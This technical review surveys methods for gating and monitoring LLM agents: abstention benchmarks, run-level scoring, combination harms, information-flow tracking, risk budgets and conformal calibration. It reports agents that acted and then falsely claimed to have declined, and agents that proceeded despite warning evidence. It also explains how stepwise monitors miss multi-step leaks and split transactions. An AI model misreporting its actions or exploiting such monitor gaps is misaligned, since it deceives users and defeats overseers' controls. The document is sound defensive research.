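When a gate ends runs, it changes the mix of tasks among the runs still going, just as failures do. In the example with database tasks, the refusal rate falls from 1% at the first step to 0.11% at step 50, even though the gate treats each kind of task the same way at every step. If a person supplied every refused step, all the runs would reach step 50 and the rate there would still be 1%. A developer who loosened the gate at late steps because of the 0.11% figure would be relying on data that includes almost no database tasks.

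Selection can also bias Zhao's comparison of repeated runs, which accounts for differences in difficulty between tasks. If every task has a constant hazard but enters the data with a probability equal to the agent's chance of completing it, the estimated Weibull shape k is about 0.58 instead of the correct value of 1.

Survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event, has standard ways to report such data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) records the step at which each agent first makes a "claim" move, which ends its run. It plots the share of runs still going and estimates the hazard among them. Runs that reach the 20-step limit count as censored, meaning that their later course is unknown. This censoring is valid because every run has the same limit.

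A gate's stops depend on what the agent was doing, so they aren't neutral censoring under Bouke's conditions. If a gate stops 20 of 100 runs halfway and four of the other 80 later do harm, treating the stops as censored assumes that the stopped runs would have done harm at the same 5% rate. But the gate stopped them because they looked dangerous. The developer can use these data to measure how often harm occurs with the gate in place, but needs ungated runs in a sandbox to find out what would have happened without it.

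### The cost of stopping late

An agent that declines a task at the start changes nothing, but in the 50-step example with 99% step coverage, a run that stops early has already executed 22 steps on average. Someone then has to work out what the agent did and either finish the task or undo those steps, and undoing them may be impossible.

Stopping partway through a task is sometimes worse than either finishing it or never starting it. For example, a user may ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a later one. If the agent stops after the cancellation, the user has no flight. Stopped-prefix loss can't represent this properly because it never falls as a run continues, while in this case booking the later flight would have repaired the damage.

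*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise when they shouldn't act. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and abstain from the other. The two tasks are identical except for a single change to the instruction, the tools or the environment, such as a missing detail or conflicting records, that makes it wrong to proceed. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, gets no pair right, and one that chooses at random gets at most 25% of pairs right.

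To pass a should-abstain task, the agent has to explicitly decline or ask for clarification. If the task involves changing something, the agent must also not make the change. A program checks the tool calls, and a language model judges the final message.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should decline. They were no better at declining when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. These models all predate June 2026, and newer ones may do better.

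The agents abstained correctly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have abstained. In 17.8% they held back without telling the user, which does no damage, and in 19.7% they went ahead. In the other 2.6%, or 115 runs, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had declined. An evaluation based only on the agent's final message would record those 115 runs as abstentions with zero loss.

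Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. An agent could avoid this by checking the whole request before its first irreversible step. This check wouldn't be enough in most of the cases where the problem appeared only during the run. In 74% of those failures, the agent had already seen the evidence in a tool result and carried on.

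### Scoring whole runs with TRACER

In *TRACER*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to identify failing runs by scoring each step on the worst of four warning signs: improbable wording, repetition, a mismatch between a tool call and its result, and a mismatch between the agent's message and the user's reply. The run's score combines the score of its worst step with the average of its worst few.

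The table shows the score's results on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks, where a run fails if it doesn't solve the user's problem. Each result is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which is the success rate among accepted runs averaged over all levels of coverage. The result for the best of four existing scores is in brackets.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
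| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.9% (51.7%) | 72.5% (68.4%) | 51.7% (39.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.7% (64.8%) | 67.0% (54.7%) | 52.0% (44.6%) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.5% (42.7%) | 63.2% (58.4%) | 61.3% (39.4%) |

TRACER did best in every case, but its average selective run risk was still between 27.5% and 48.3%. Part of that risk comes from the models, which are much weaker than current ones. The averages also don't measure how much coverage would remain at a particular risk limit, such as 5%.

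Rejecting a finished run works well when the run produces only an answer. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents via Semantic Abstraction Trajectories*, Kazeev and Ustyuzhanin used five attempts by DeepSeek-V3.2 at each problem in a set of Olympiad science problems. Discarding low-scoring attempts raised accuracy from 58.2% to 68.0%. A retail agent can change an order during its run, so it needs a warning of a likely mistake before it makes the change.

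With Gemini 2.5 Pro, TRACER's score crossed its alarm threshold within the first fifth of the run in 68.0% of failed runs in the airline domain, 97.3% in retail and 97.4% in telecom. Tayebati and colleagues calculated these rates from failed runs only, so an alarm that went off early in every run would score 100%.

The retail results give a rough lower bound on false alarms. The whole-run score ranked a random failed run above a random successful one 67.3% of the time. If the early alarm ranks runs no better than that, catching 97.3% of failures means also flagging at least 1 − 0.673/0.973, or 31%, of the successful runs. Stopping every flagged run would then prevent at least that share of otherwise successful runs from finishing.

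## Harms that arise only from combinations of steps

In an example from Yu and colleagues, an agent opens a private certificate, copies one field into a note, and later emails the note to someone outside the organisation. Each step can pass a check on its own, but together they leak private information. The table compares this leak with a harmless run, assuming that the agent may read certificates, write notes and email outside partners.

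| Step | Run A | Run B | Harmful by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the private certificate | Reads the private certificate | no |
| 2 | Copies a field of the certificate into a note | Copies a public document into a note | no |
| 3 | Emails the note outside | Emails the note outside | no |

Someone who labels each step on its own will give both runs the same three labels, even though only run A leaks anything. No formula based only on these labels can therefore give the right risk for both runs. The union bound, for example, would add three zeros and give each run a risk of zero. CORA's step-by-step labels have this weakness.

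An annotator who reads the whole run can mark the email in run A as the harmful step, and the union bound then applies again. But the gate has to decide before the email goes out, and it can't reproduce that label if it receives only the email.

*SciTrace* (2026) reports cases of this kind among agents that do scientific research. On some test tasks, an existing monitor approved every tool call, but a language model that read the whole run judged it unsafe. A check on the sequence of calls caught 78.8% of these cases.

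### Flows, totals and states

In the certificate example, the harm comes from data flowing between steps. Whether the email is harmful depends on where its contents came from, and the agent may have done a lot of unrelated work between obtaining them and sending the email.

Other harms accumulate across steps. An agent with a limit of $500 per payment can spend $25,000 by making 50 payments. Disclosures also add up, since a postcode, a birth date and a job title may each fit thousands of people but together identify one. No single payment or disclosure causes the harm, and their order doesn't matter. A limit on each step can control the total only if it is very strict. To keep the total of 50 payments to at most $5,000, the limit would have to be $100 per payment, which would block a legitimate payment of $400.

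An action can also be safe in some states and harmful in others. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that moves an internal file into a workspace folder and later creates a public link. The link would have been harmless without the earlier move. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a household example in which an agent has to switch off a fan before cleaning it. In this case, the earlier step makes a dangerous action safe.

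Risk ratings for individual tools miss all of these harms. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) proposes giving an agent only the tools it needs and rates each tool as low, medium or high risk. The paper acknowledges that its ratings don't cover tools that are harmless alone but dangerous together.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a minimal formal example in which a system with only capability u₁ or only capability u₂ cannot reach a forbidden outcome f, but a system with both can. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. Of 900 multi-tool runs from public benchmarks, 42.6% contained a step that needed several earlier results at once. Such steps are usually ordinary work, like booking a flight after checking both the price and the visa rules, so the figure doesn't measure how often harm occurs. Spera's method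 can quickly list everything a set of capabilities makes possible, but only if the developer has written down all the rules for combining them.

### The cost of missing context

Yu and colleagues calculated how much harmless work a gate must block if it can't distinguish harmful runs from harmless ones. Suppose a share p of runs leads to a harmful email. The rest lead to a harmless email, and the gate's scores are the same in both kinds of run at every step up to and including the email. Let q be the probability that the email goes out. Because the scores match, q is the same for both kinds. Harm occurs only if the run is of the harmful kind and the email goes out, so

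run risk = p × q.

Keeping run risk at or below a requires q ≤ a/p. The gate must therefore prevent the harmless email with a probability of at least

1 − a/p.

With p = 10% and a = 2%, this is 80%. In 1,000 runs, the numbers are:

| | Harmful emails | Harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Without a gate | 100 | 900 |
| Sent, at most | 20 | 180 |
| Prevented, at least | 80 | 720 |

The gate blocks nine harmless emails for every leak it stops. Lowering the limit from 2% to 1% would raise the share of harmless emails it must block to 90%. If only 2% of runs were harmful, the gate could meet the 2% limit without blocking any emails.

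The scores have to match throughout the run, because an earlier difference could stop one kind of run before it reaches the email. Making some decisions at random doesn't help, since the proof already allows for that. If the gate receives identical information about both kinds of run, a better scoring model can't help either, and the only solution is to give the gate more information.

### Scoring the history with the proposal

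The simplest way to give a gate more information is to show it the run's history. Yu and colleagues tested how much of that history a gate needs, using constructed runs in which they knew where every leak was.

In the first set, 80 runs read a private record, summarise it and send the summary outside, while another 80 do the same with a public record. The second set adds two more kinds of harmless run to these 160. Eighty runs read and summarise a private record but send nothing outside, and another 80 read a private record and then send an unrelated public one. The third set has 2,000 runs of 20 actions each, which alternate between a private task and an unrelated harmless one. About 40% of these runs send private data outside at the sixteenth action.

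Their own method, G-CARB, links steps that share an identifier, a declared input or copied text. If a chain of links connects a private record to the proposed send, the scorer receives only the steps on such chains. Otherwise it receives the proposal and the earlier steps that lead to it. The scorer adds up fixed weights, including 0.25 for sending something outside, 0.10 for an earlier private record among the steps it receives, and 0.52 for a chain from a private record to the send.

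The table shows the share of runs that each gate stopped, with thresholds calibrated to a 10% limit on run risk.

| Information given to the scorer | Leaks and public sends | Leaks and three kinds of harmless run | Interleaved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action only | 100% | 75% | 39% |
| Full history | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Recent steps only | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Random steps, as many as G-CARB selects | 100% | 75% | 90.5% |
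| Linked steps (G-CARB) | 50% | 25% | 39% |
| *Share of runs that leak* | *50%* | *25%* | *39%* |

Every gate prevented every leak, so a figure higher than the one in the last row means the gate also stopped harmless runs. The gate given only the proposed action stopped all the public sends in the first set. The formula requires stopping at least 80% of them (1 − 0.10/0.50), but a fixed threshold has to allow or block all sends with the same score.

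Simpler information sometimes worked as well as G-CARB. The full history and the recent steps matched it in the first set, and the proposed action alone matched it on the interleaved tasks, probably because the leaking message contained a recognisable marker. The full history did badly on those tasks, partly because a private record raises the score even when it is unrelated to the proposed action.

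Only G-CARB avoided unnecessary stops in all three sets. However, Yu and colleagues designed the sets to test this mechanism, and a random selection of equal size worked about as well on the AgentDojo runs.

A scorer can also receive the right information and fail to use it. In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) gave open-source guard models pairs of runs that differed only in the schema of the tool being called (the formal description of the tool and its inputs). The models did no better than chance at telling the safe run from the unsafe one, even though their internal states contained the difference. A linear classifier trained on such internal states averaged a macro-F1 score of 80.7 across six benchmarks, while the best open guard model scored 62.3. Macro-F1 gives safe and unsafe runs equal weight.

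### Tracking information flow

G-CARB uses links between steps as evidence for a score. Information-flow control, a stricter approach from security engineering, attaches a label such as "private" to data at its source, copies the label to everything derived from that data, and blocks labelled data from leaving. It can stop the certificate leak without estimating any probabilities.

It is hard to decide what counts as derived. A language model may draw on anything it has read, so a cautious system would label everything the agent writes after opening the certificate, including the harmless email in run B. A system that looks only for copied text or shared identifiers blocks less but can miss a paraphrase.

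Yu and colleagues measured the second problem by removing evidence from their first set of runs while keeping the gate's threshold fixed. The gate found every leak when it still had either the recorded identifiers or the exact text. It found none when both were removed, and half the runs leaked, as they would have without a gate.

Recalibration can restore the limit on run risk, but it may reduce coverage to zero. When Yu and colleagues removed 20% of the links from the interleaved runs and recalibrated, the gate met its 10% limit by stopping every run.

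### Looking ahead

Some gates screen proposed actions by their predicted consequences. Zhao and colleagues tested this with four language models as agents, on digital office workflows and simulated household tasks. In their strictest setup, a second call to the same model predicted the consequences of each action, and the gate sent the action back for revision if the forecast was bad. The table shows the resulting change in three scores, in points out of 100, compared with no prediction.

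| Model | Keeping to rules (digital) | Completing tasks (digital) | Completing tasks safely (household) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +8.3 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +2.7 | +0.1 | +12.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | +10.1 | −8.4 | −7.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +5.8 | −4.7 | −1.5 |

All four models broke fewer rules on the digital tasks, but only one completed more household tasks safely. The digital tasks used 6.3 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the household tasks used 3.2 times as many. Offering the forecasts only as advice was less effective, and two of the four models then followed the rules less well than they did with no forecast.

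Several models detected far fewer risky steps when they had to forecast risk beyond the current action. Their overall accuracy often stayed high because most steps are harmless, and a model can classify those correctly while missing many of the risky ones.

Zhao and colleagues also altered what Qwen3.5-27B received on the digital tasks.

| Feedback on the proposed action | Keeping to rules | Completing tasks |
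|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Normal verdict with an irrelevant explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Actual result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed forecasts, which mark safe actions as risky and risky ones as safe, produced the best score for following rules. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so this result is an example of low accepted loss at very low coverage.

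The sandbox result is more relevant to combination harms. The system tried the proposed action in a copy of the environment and gave the gate the exact result, yet the scores were no better than with an ordinary forecast. Copying a certificate field into a note has a harmless result in a sandbox too, because the danger comes from what the agent does with the note later.

### DreamGuard's prefix-risk score

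DreamGuard uses a small neural network to keep a fixed-size numerical summary of the run and predict how the proposed action would change it, rather than predicting future events in words. It uses the predicted summary to compute an immediate-hazard score for the action itself and a prefix-risk score for the danger building up in the run so far.

Lin, Yu and colleagues trained the prefix-risk score on runs in which they knew the first harmful step. The target score is 1 for that step and the one before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 for earlier steps. Because early signs are weak, DreamGuard averages this score over time in two ways and combines the averages with the immediate-hazard score so that any one strong signal can raise the total.

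The threshold for the combined score comes from the highest score in each safe calibration run. This limits how many safe runs have even one false alarm, which protects run coverage on harmless tasks, but it doesn't limit how many harmful runs get through.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark of runs in which risk builds gradually, DreamGuard intervened before the first harmful step in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe runs. The false-alarm rates of all seven guardrails in the comparison are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test had 27 safe runs and that DreamGuard raised a false alarm in one. If so, its underlying false-alarm rate could be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

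The same thresholds gave a false-alarm rate of 29.4% on AgentDojo, whose runs were not used for training or calibration. On ASSE-Security, a benchmark that mainly contains immediate hazards, the rate was 9.8%, and DreamGuard intervened early in 34.8% of unsafe runs. Removing the prefix-risk score raised false alarms to 24.9% and lowered early interventions to 25.8%, so the score does help somewhat.

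In a live test on 100 tasks, an agent based on GPT-5.1 acted safely on 73% of the unsafe tasks with DreamGuard and 19% without it. It completed 90% of the harmless tasks with DreamGuard and 94% without it. The calibration target for this test allowed false alarms in up to 60% of safe runs, so the guarantee was much weaker than the agent's measured performance.

DreamGuard is also fast, taking about 25 milliseconds per check. By comparison, *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) reports that simulating three possible futures, each two steps long, added 6.7 seconds per step to an agent that otherwise took 3.9 seconds per step.

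### Budgets that provably add up

When harm accumulates over steps, a gate can keep a running total and refuse any step that would push the total over a set limit. This limits the harm only if the amount recorded for each step is at least as large as the harm the step adds. Differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much published statistics reveal about individuals, provides amounts that meet this condition.

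A differentially private query adds random noise to its answer. Its privacy loss is at most ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With two queries, the factors multiply:

e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

The losses therefore add up, a result that *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy* (2022) calls basic composition. A hundred queries with a loss of 0.1 each have a total loss of at most 10. A more advanced theorem lowers this limit to about 5.9 but adds a small term, here 1 in 100,000, to the probability bound.

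An analyst may choose each query after seeing the earlier answers, much as an agent chooses its next action. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (2016) introduced the privacy filter, a stopping rule that halts the analysis before total privacy loss exceeds a preset budget. The rule works even if the analyst also decides along the way how much loss each query may cause. According to *DDUO* (2021), which tracks privacy loss in running programs, allowing these choices leaves the basic composition bound unchanged and slightly weakens the advanced one.

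The ε values can safely be added because each is a worst-case bound that holds whatever the earlier answers were. A guarantee on the hazard also holds given what happened before. Most agent actions have no such bound. For example, an email that contains a certificate field reveals that field without any noise, so no finite ε applies.

### Budgets for agents

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give an agent one risk budget for a whole run. If the budget is B and earlier steps have used C, the next step must fit within B − C, so a risky early step leaves less room for later ones. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes, estimates the harm from each and averages the worst ones, giving the most weight to the most harmful. An ordinary average could hide a rare disaster. For example, an action that causes no harm 99% of the time and 100 units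 of harm otherwise has an average harm of only 1 unit, but the average over the worst 1% of outcomes is 100.

With Llama 3 70B as the agent, direct attacks succeeded 43.5% of the time with the defence, compared with 87.75% without a defence and 71.25% with the best alternative. However, the scores counted against the budget come from hand-written rules and a language model's ratings. Nothing ensures that these scores cover the real harm, so staying within the budget doesn't prove that a run is safe.

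Money is easier to count, although several agents may be spending it at once. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated a company with 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company would accept at most $250,000 in total unrecoverable losses. When a price alert prompted all the agents to buy at once, every order passed its own check, but the total loss averaged 2.4 times the limit. With 1,000 agents, it was 48 times the limit.

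A shared budget kept losses at about half the limit however many agents there were. It counted 52% of each order's value against the budget, an amount that the unrecoverable loss would exceed only 5% of the time. An attacker who split a large transfer into small ones could move $1.5 million past the individual checks, but only $459,000 past the shared budget.

The results depended heavily on the charges. When the charges were half as large as they should have been, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of simulations. When the event that prompted the purchases also cut the average recovery from 75% to 25%, losses exceeded the limit in 59% of simulations, although the budget still appeared to be within its limit. Cumulative budgets are therefore vulnerable to correlated losses, which charges set separately for each order don't account for.

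A shared budget can also block legitimate work. After the burst of purchases used it up, ordinary orders had to wait for the next reset. In another simulation, one misbehaving group of agents reduced the work that an innocent group could do to 48% of normal. Giving each group its own smaller budget within the total raised this to 89%.

Resetting the budget often would reduce waiting but weaken the limit. An attacker who spread purchases over three budget periods got 72% of them through. A budget that resets on every run has the same weakness, because an agent could stay within it each time while small payments or disclosures added up across runs.

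## Calibrating one threshold on whole runs

A developer can treat each run as one data point instead of combining guarantees for single steps. Someone reads the whole run and records a single loss, such as 1 if it leaked private data and 0 if it didn't. A leak that takes three harmless-looking steps counts like any other. The developer then sets one threshold that keeps the expected loss per run below a target. The runs have to be exchangeable, but the steps within a run can depend on each other in any way.

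### Counting losses

Suppose a developer has 199 labelled runs and wants an expected loss of at most 5%. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary loss for the next run, so a threshold is acceptable if

(1 + number of losses) / 200 ≤ 0.05.

The gate may therefore let through at most 9 losses. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies the same rule to a language model's answers to reasoning problems. With 300 problems and a 6.5% target, at most 18 wrong answers may pass, and the expected risk on a new problem is at most 19/301, or 6.31%.

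Suppose the gate becomes more permissive as its threshold rises. Each harmful run then has a critical threshold, the lowest setting at which the gate would let the harm happen. The rule sets the threshold just below the tenth-lowest critical threshold among the 199 runs. (If fewer than ten runs are harmful, the gate can allow everything.) The next run can do harm only if its critical threshold is among the ten lowest of all 200 runs. Under exchangeability, each of the 200 is equally likely to be the new one, regardless of what happens inside a run, so this probability is at most 10/200, or 5%.

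The sample size is the number of runs, so 199 runs of 50 steps count as 199 cases, not 9,950. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) calibrates thresholds for individual fields of tool calls, and acknowledges that fields from the same run may be correlated, which would make the effective sample size smaller than the number of fields.

Runs can also be related. If a developer collects 200 runs by trying 50 tasks four times each, a run on a user's new task isn't exchangeable with those 200. Using one run per task avoids this. Yu and colleagues kept related runs on the same side of each split in one of their constructed test sets, and they present those results without a guarantee.

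### Scoring a run by its worst step

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an early use of this idea for robots that follow written instructions. At each step, a language model lists four possible next actions, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a confidence. The robot keeps the options whose confidence reaches a cutoff. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

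To calibrate the cutoff, the developers mark the correct action at every step of each example sequence. The sequence's score is the lowest confidence the model gave to any of these correct actions. If the three correct actions in a sequence had confidences of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the score is 0.4. A cutoff of 0.4 or lower keeps the correct action at all three steps, and a higher cutoff drops it at the second. A single cutoff calibrated on these scores therefore keeps the correct action at every step of a new sequence with the chosen probability. The robot can apply the cutoff at each step without knowing what comes later.

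The example sequences show only what happens after correct actions, but a real robot can make a mistake and reach a situation that none of them contains. The proof still holds because, as long as the options kept include the correct action, either the robot takes it or the person picks it, and the run stays on the correct path. The run can leave that path only when the correct action is missing from the options, which already counts as a failure.

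This argument assumes that the person always chooses correctly and that the robot can physically carry out the plan. If several actions are acceptable, the person must pick whichever of them the model ranked highest. Ren and colleagues also calibrate more strictly than the target requires, so that the guarantee holds with 99% confidence for the calibration set they drew. With 400 sequences, a 25% limit on errors becomes roughly a 20% limit during calibration.

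In a test, the multi-step version of KnowNo controlled a robot arm that sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences, which the instructions only partly revealed. The target was 75% success. In 50 trials, the plan was correct 76% of the time, compared with 41% for a robot that never asked for help. But KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and in 92% of trials. If any human help disqualifies a run, run coverage was 8%. The guarantee limits how often the robot and the person together fail, but not how often the person has to step in.

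*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) does the same for a three-stage text-processing pipeline that finds names in a sentence, links them to entries in a knowledge base and classifies them. Each stage has a score that is higher when a label fits worse. The pipeline's score is the maximum over its stages, and conformal prediction sets one cutoff for it. If the data, including the true labels, are exchangeable across sentences, the probability that all three stages' answer sets contain their true labels is at least 1 − α. An equal split of the error budget would give each stage a third of α even if one stage caused nearly all the failures. The maximum accounts for such differences, and for failures that coincide, because it combines the stages' scores on the same sentence.

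For a 90% target, Kotte reports joint set coverage of 96.4% with PASC, 93.4% with an equal split, and 86.5% when each stage is calibrated separately at 90%. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the theorem concerns the scores of the true labels, but the implementation scores the models' predicted labels. The percentages therefore measure how often all three stages were confident enough, not how often their answer sets contained the true labels.

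PASC also reached only 76.6% when the target was 80%. Kotte attributes this to the shape of the score distribution, but the theorem holds for any distribution. The calibration and test sentences probably differed, which would violate the theorem's assumption of exchangeability and could explain the shortfall. In one of Kotte's checks, with a 90% target, the first stage reached 86.0% on the original test sentences but averaged 90.2% when Kotte pooled and reshuffled the two sets.

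Both methods need the scores of all steps on the same runs. Li points out that a company that buys its stages from different vendors may receive only a pass or fail for each stage. Li's audits of finished pipelines are meant for that situation, and Li recommends PASC's approach when the scores are available.

### Accepting or rejecting a finished run

KnowNo and PASC require a correct answer at every step, which an open-ended task may not have. ToolChain-CRC, the method of Opoku and Banahene, needs only a failure label and a risk score for each finished run. Their default formula combines the step scores S₁ to S_T into

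S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T).

They also allow a weighted average, which can rank runs differently:

| Run | Combined score | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps at 0.05 and one at 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| 20 steps at 0.05 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

The default formula treats the long, uneventful run as riskier, which is right if the scores are accurate probabilities of independent failures. If the scores are only rough warning levels, the formula will reject long runs just for being long. The guarantee holds either way, because the score affects only how many good runs the gate accepts at a given level of risk.

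If complete runs are exchangeable, their theorem limits the expected accepted-run loss to at most α. It doesn't limit selective run risk, which can be much higher. In one of their tests, a scripted agent answered questions from SQuAD, a public collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, by retrieving a passage and sometimes calling a counting tool. Halfway through, the tasks became much harder. A version of ToolChain-CRC that adjusts for such changes then had an accepted-run loss of 5.5%, below its 8% target. But it rejected 86.4% of the runs, and about 40% of the 13.6% it accepted had failed (5.5/13.6).

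Opoku and Banahene also prove that checking only final answers can miss failures earlier in the run. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if an earlier step failed, for example because the agent retrieved the wrong document. Then

accepted-run loss = E[A × V] + E[A × (1 − V) × U].

Suppose that among 1,000 runs, a gate accepts 16 with visibly wrong answers and 64 with plausible answers based on the wrong document. A developer who checks only the final answers will measure a loss of 1.6% when the full loss is 8%, and checking more answers wouldn't reveal the difference.

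They compared the two kinds of calibration on another scripted question-answering agent. After retrieval became harder, a gate calibrated on final answers rejected 58.8% of runs and had a loss of 12.2%, while a gate calibrated on whole runs rejected 55.0% and had a loss of 1.0%. The improvement therefore came from a score that included whether the retrieved passage supported the answer, rather than from rejecting more runs.

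### An alarm during the run

Rejecting a finished run can't undo an email or a payment, so ToolChain-CRC also has an alarm that can stop the agent partway. The alarm works like a series of bets that the run has become too risky.

Suppose that when a run is going acceptably, each step has at most a 20% chance of showing a warning sign, whatever happened before. The alarm starts with a stake of 1. Each warning multiplies the stake by 5/3, and each step without one multiplies it by 5/6. At a 20% warning rate, the average factor is

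0.2 × 5/3 + 0.8 × 5/6 = 1,

so the stake has no tendency to grow. Six warnings in a row would raise it to 21. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 in an acceptable run is at most 1/20, however long the run lasts. An alarm set at 20 therefore stops at most 5% of acceptable runs.

The inequality limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the alarm goes off before harm occurs, or at all. Opoku and Banahene's formula also uses the actual loss at each step, which an auditor may only be able to determine afterwards. A live alarm therefore has to use estimated scores, and the 5% limit then holds only if those scores satisfy the same condition.

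In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) learn the warning signs from completed runs. One possible sign is that the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. They tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software issues, with a coding agent built on the small model Ministral 3 8B. The alarm saved 34.5% of the tokens and went off in 13.6% of the runs that didn't need intervention.

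Chen and colleagues prove limits on both needless and missed interventions, provided runs are exchangeable within each of the two groups and the learned rule is stable when one training run is left out. But an intervention can count as successful even if it comes after a harmful action, so these limits don't bound stopped-prefix loss.

### Charging for harm done before the stop

CARB, the procedure underlying Yu and colleagues' G-CARB, calibrates stopped-prefix loss directly. The developer records runs without a gate, then replays each one at every candidate threshold. Each replay follows the log until a proposal scores above the threshold. The declared list of harmful events, which Yu and colleagues call a harm ledger, determines whether the steps before that point did any harm.

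Suppose a logged run looks like this:

| Step | Action | Score | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a private record | 0.14 | no |
| 2 | Summarises it | 0.05 | no |
| 3 | Deletes an unrelated draft | 0.62 | no |
| 4 | Emails the summary outside | 0.45 | yes |

At a threshold of 0.50, the gate stops the run at step 3 and the loss is 0. At 0.70, it allows all four steps and the loss is 1. The critical threshold is 0.62, the highest score up to and including the harmful action. Like PASC, CARB therefore depends on a maximum, but scores after the first harmful action have no effect. A gate can also prevent harm for the wrong reason. At 0.50, it stops the run over a harmless deletion, but it would have allowed the harmful email that came next.

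Raising the threshold can only lengthen the part of the run that the agent executes, and an event stays in the ledger once it has occurred. The loss therefore never falls as the threshold rises, which is the monotonicity that conformal risk control requires. If runs are exchangeable and the developer fixes the scorer, the ledger and the list of thresholds before calibration, the expected stopped-prefix loss on the next run is at most α.

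Replaying a log gives the same result as running the gate live only if the gate does not influence the agent before it stops the run. The gate must not issue warnings, edit the prompt or change the environment, and it must receive the same information in both settings. Under these conditions, and with the same random choices by the agent and the environment, the two runs match until the first refusal.

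Yu and colleagues tested CARB on 984 AgentDojo runs from each of two models, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen3-14B. They randomly split each model's runs into 492 for calibration and 492 for testing, and repeated this 200 times. At a 5% budget, a threshold could let through at most 23 harmful calibration runs. The table gives average test results for a gate that scores each proposal together with a random selection of earlier steps. This gate performed about as well as G-CARB.

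| Model | Budget | Runs with harm before any stop | Runs stopped | Tasks completed before a handoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 97.7% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 3.5% | 51.5% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 7.7% | 33.2% | 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 20% | 13.3% | 0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3 | 2.5% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 4.1% | 99.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 8.5% | 53.5% | 10.7% |
| Qwen3 | 20% | 15.9% | 32.0% | 19.6% |

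Average harm was below the budget in every row, but the gate had to stop nearly every Qwen3 run to reduce the share containing harm from 22.5% without a gate to under 5%. The scorer evidently couldn't separate Qwen3's harmful runs from its harmless ones at that level.

Because Yu and colleagues shuffled a fixed set of runs, exchangeability held by design, so the experiment shows how much is lost under each budget on AgentDojo but doesn't test whether a threshold would work on new kinds of tasks. They also ran the gate live on 64 runs by Qwen2.5, with a threshold calibrated for the 5% budget. The gate stopped 22 of the 48 runs that contained an attack and seven of the 16 that didn't, and one attacked run did harm. The live scores and decisions exactly matched a recomputation, so the software worked as intended, but 64 selected runs are too few to test the 5% limit.

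### How run length hides harm

Yu and colleagues also calibrated a gate on harm per executed step, counting at most one harmful action per run and averaging the rate across runs. The gate kept this rate within budget but did little or nothing to reduce the share of runs with harm.

| Model | Step budget | Harm per executed step | Runs with harm | Runs with harm, no gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
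| Qwen2.5 | 10% | 2.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 5% | 3.4% | 15.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

In three of the four cases, harm was as common as with no gate, because a run's harmless actions dilute its harm rate. If an agent does harm at its twentieth action, that rate is at most 1/20, or 5%. Every run could end this way and the agent would still meet a 5% step budget.

Harmless steps after the harm also lower the rate, so for each threshold, Yu and colleagues calibrated on the highest rate that a run reached at that threshold or any stricter one. Even with this adjustment, harmless steps before the harm still lower the rate.

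AgentDojo's runs are short. Qwen2.5's harm rates of 2.7% per step and 13.3% per run imply that a typical harmful run had about five actions. If each run had 50 actions and 13.3% of runs still contained harm, the step rate would be 0.27%. An agent that takes more steps can therefore meet the same step budget while doing harm in a larger share of its runs.

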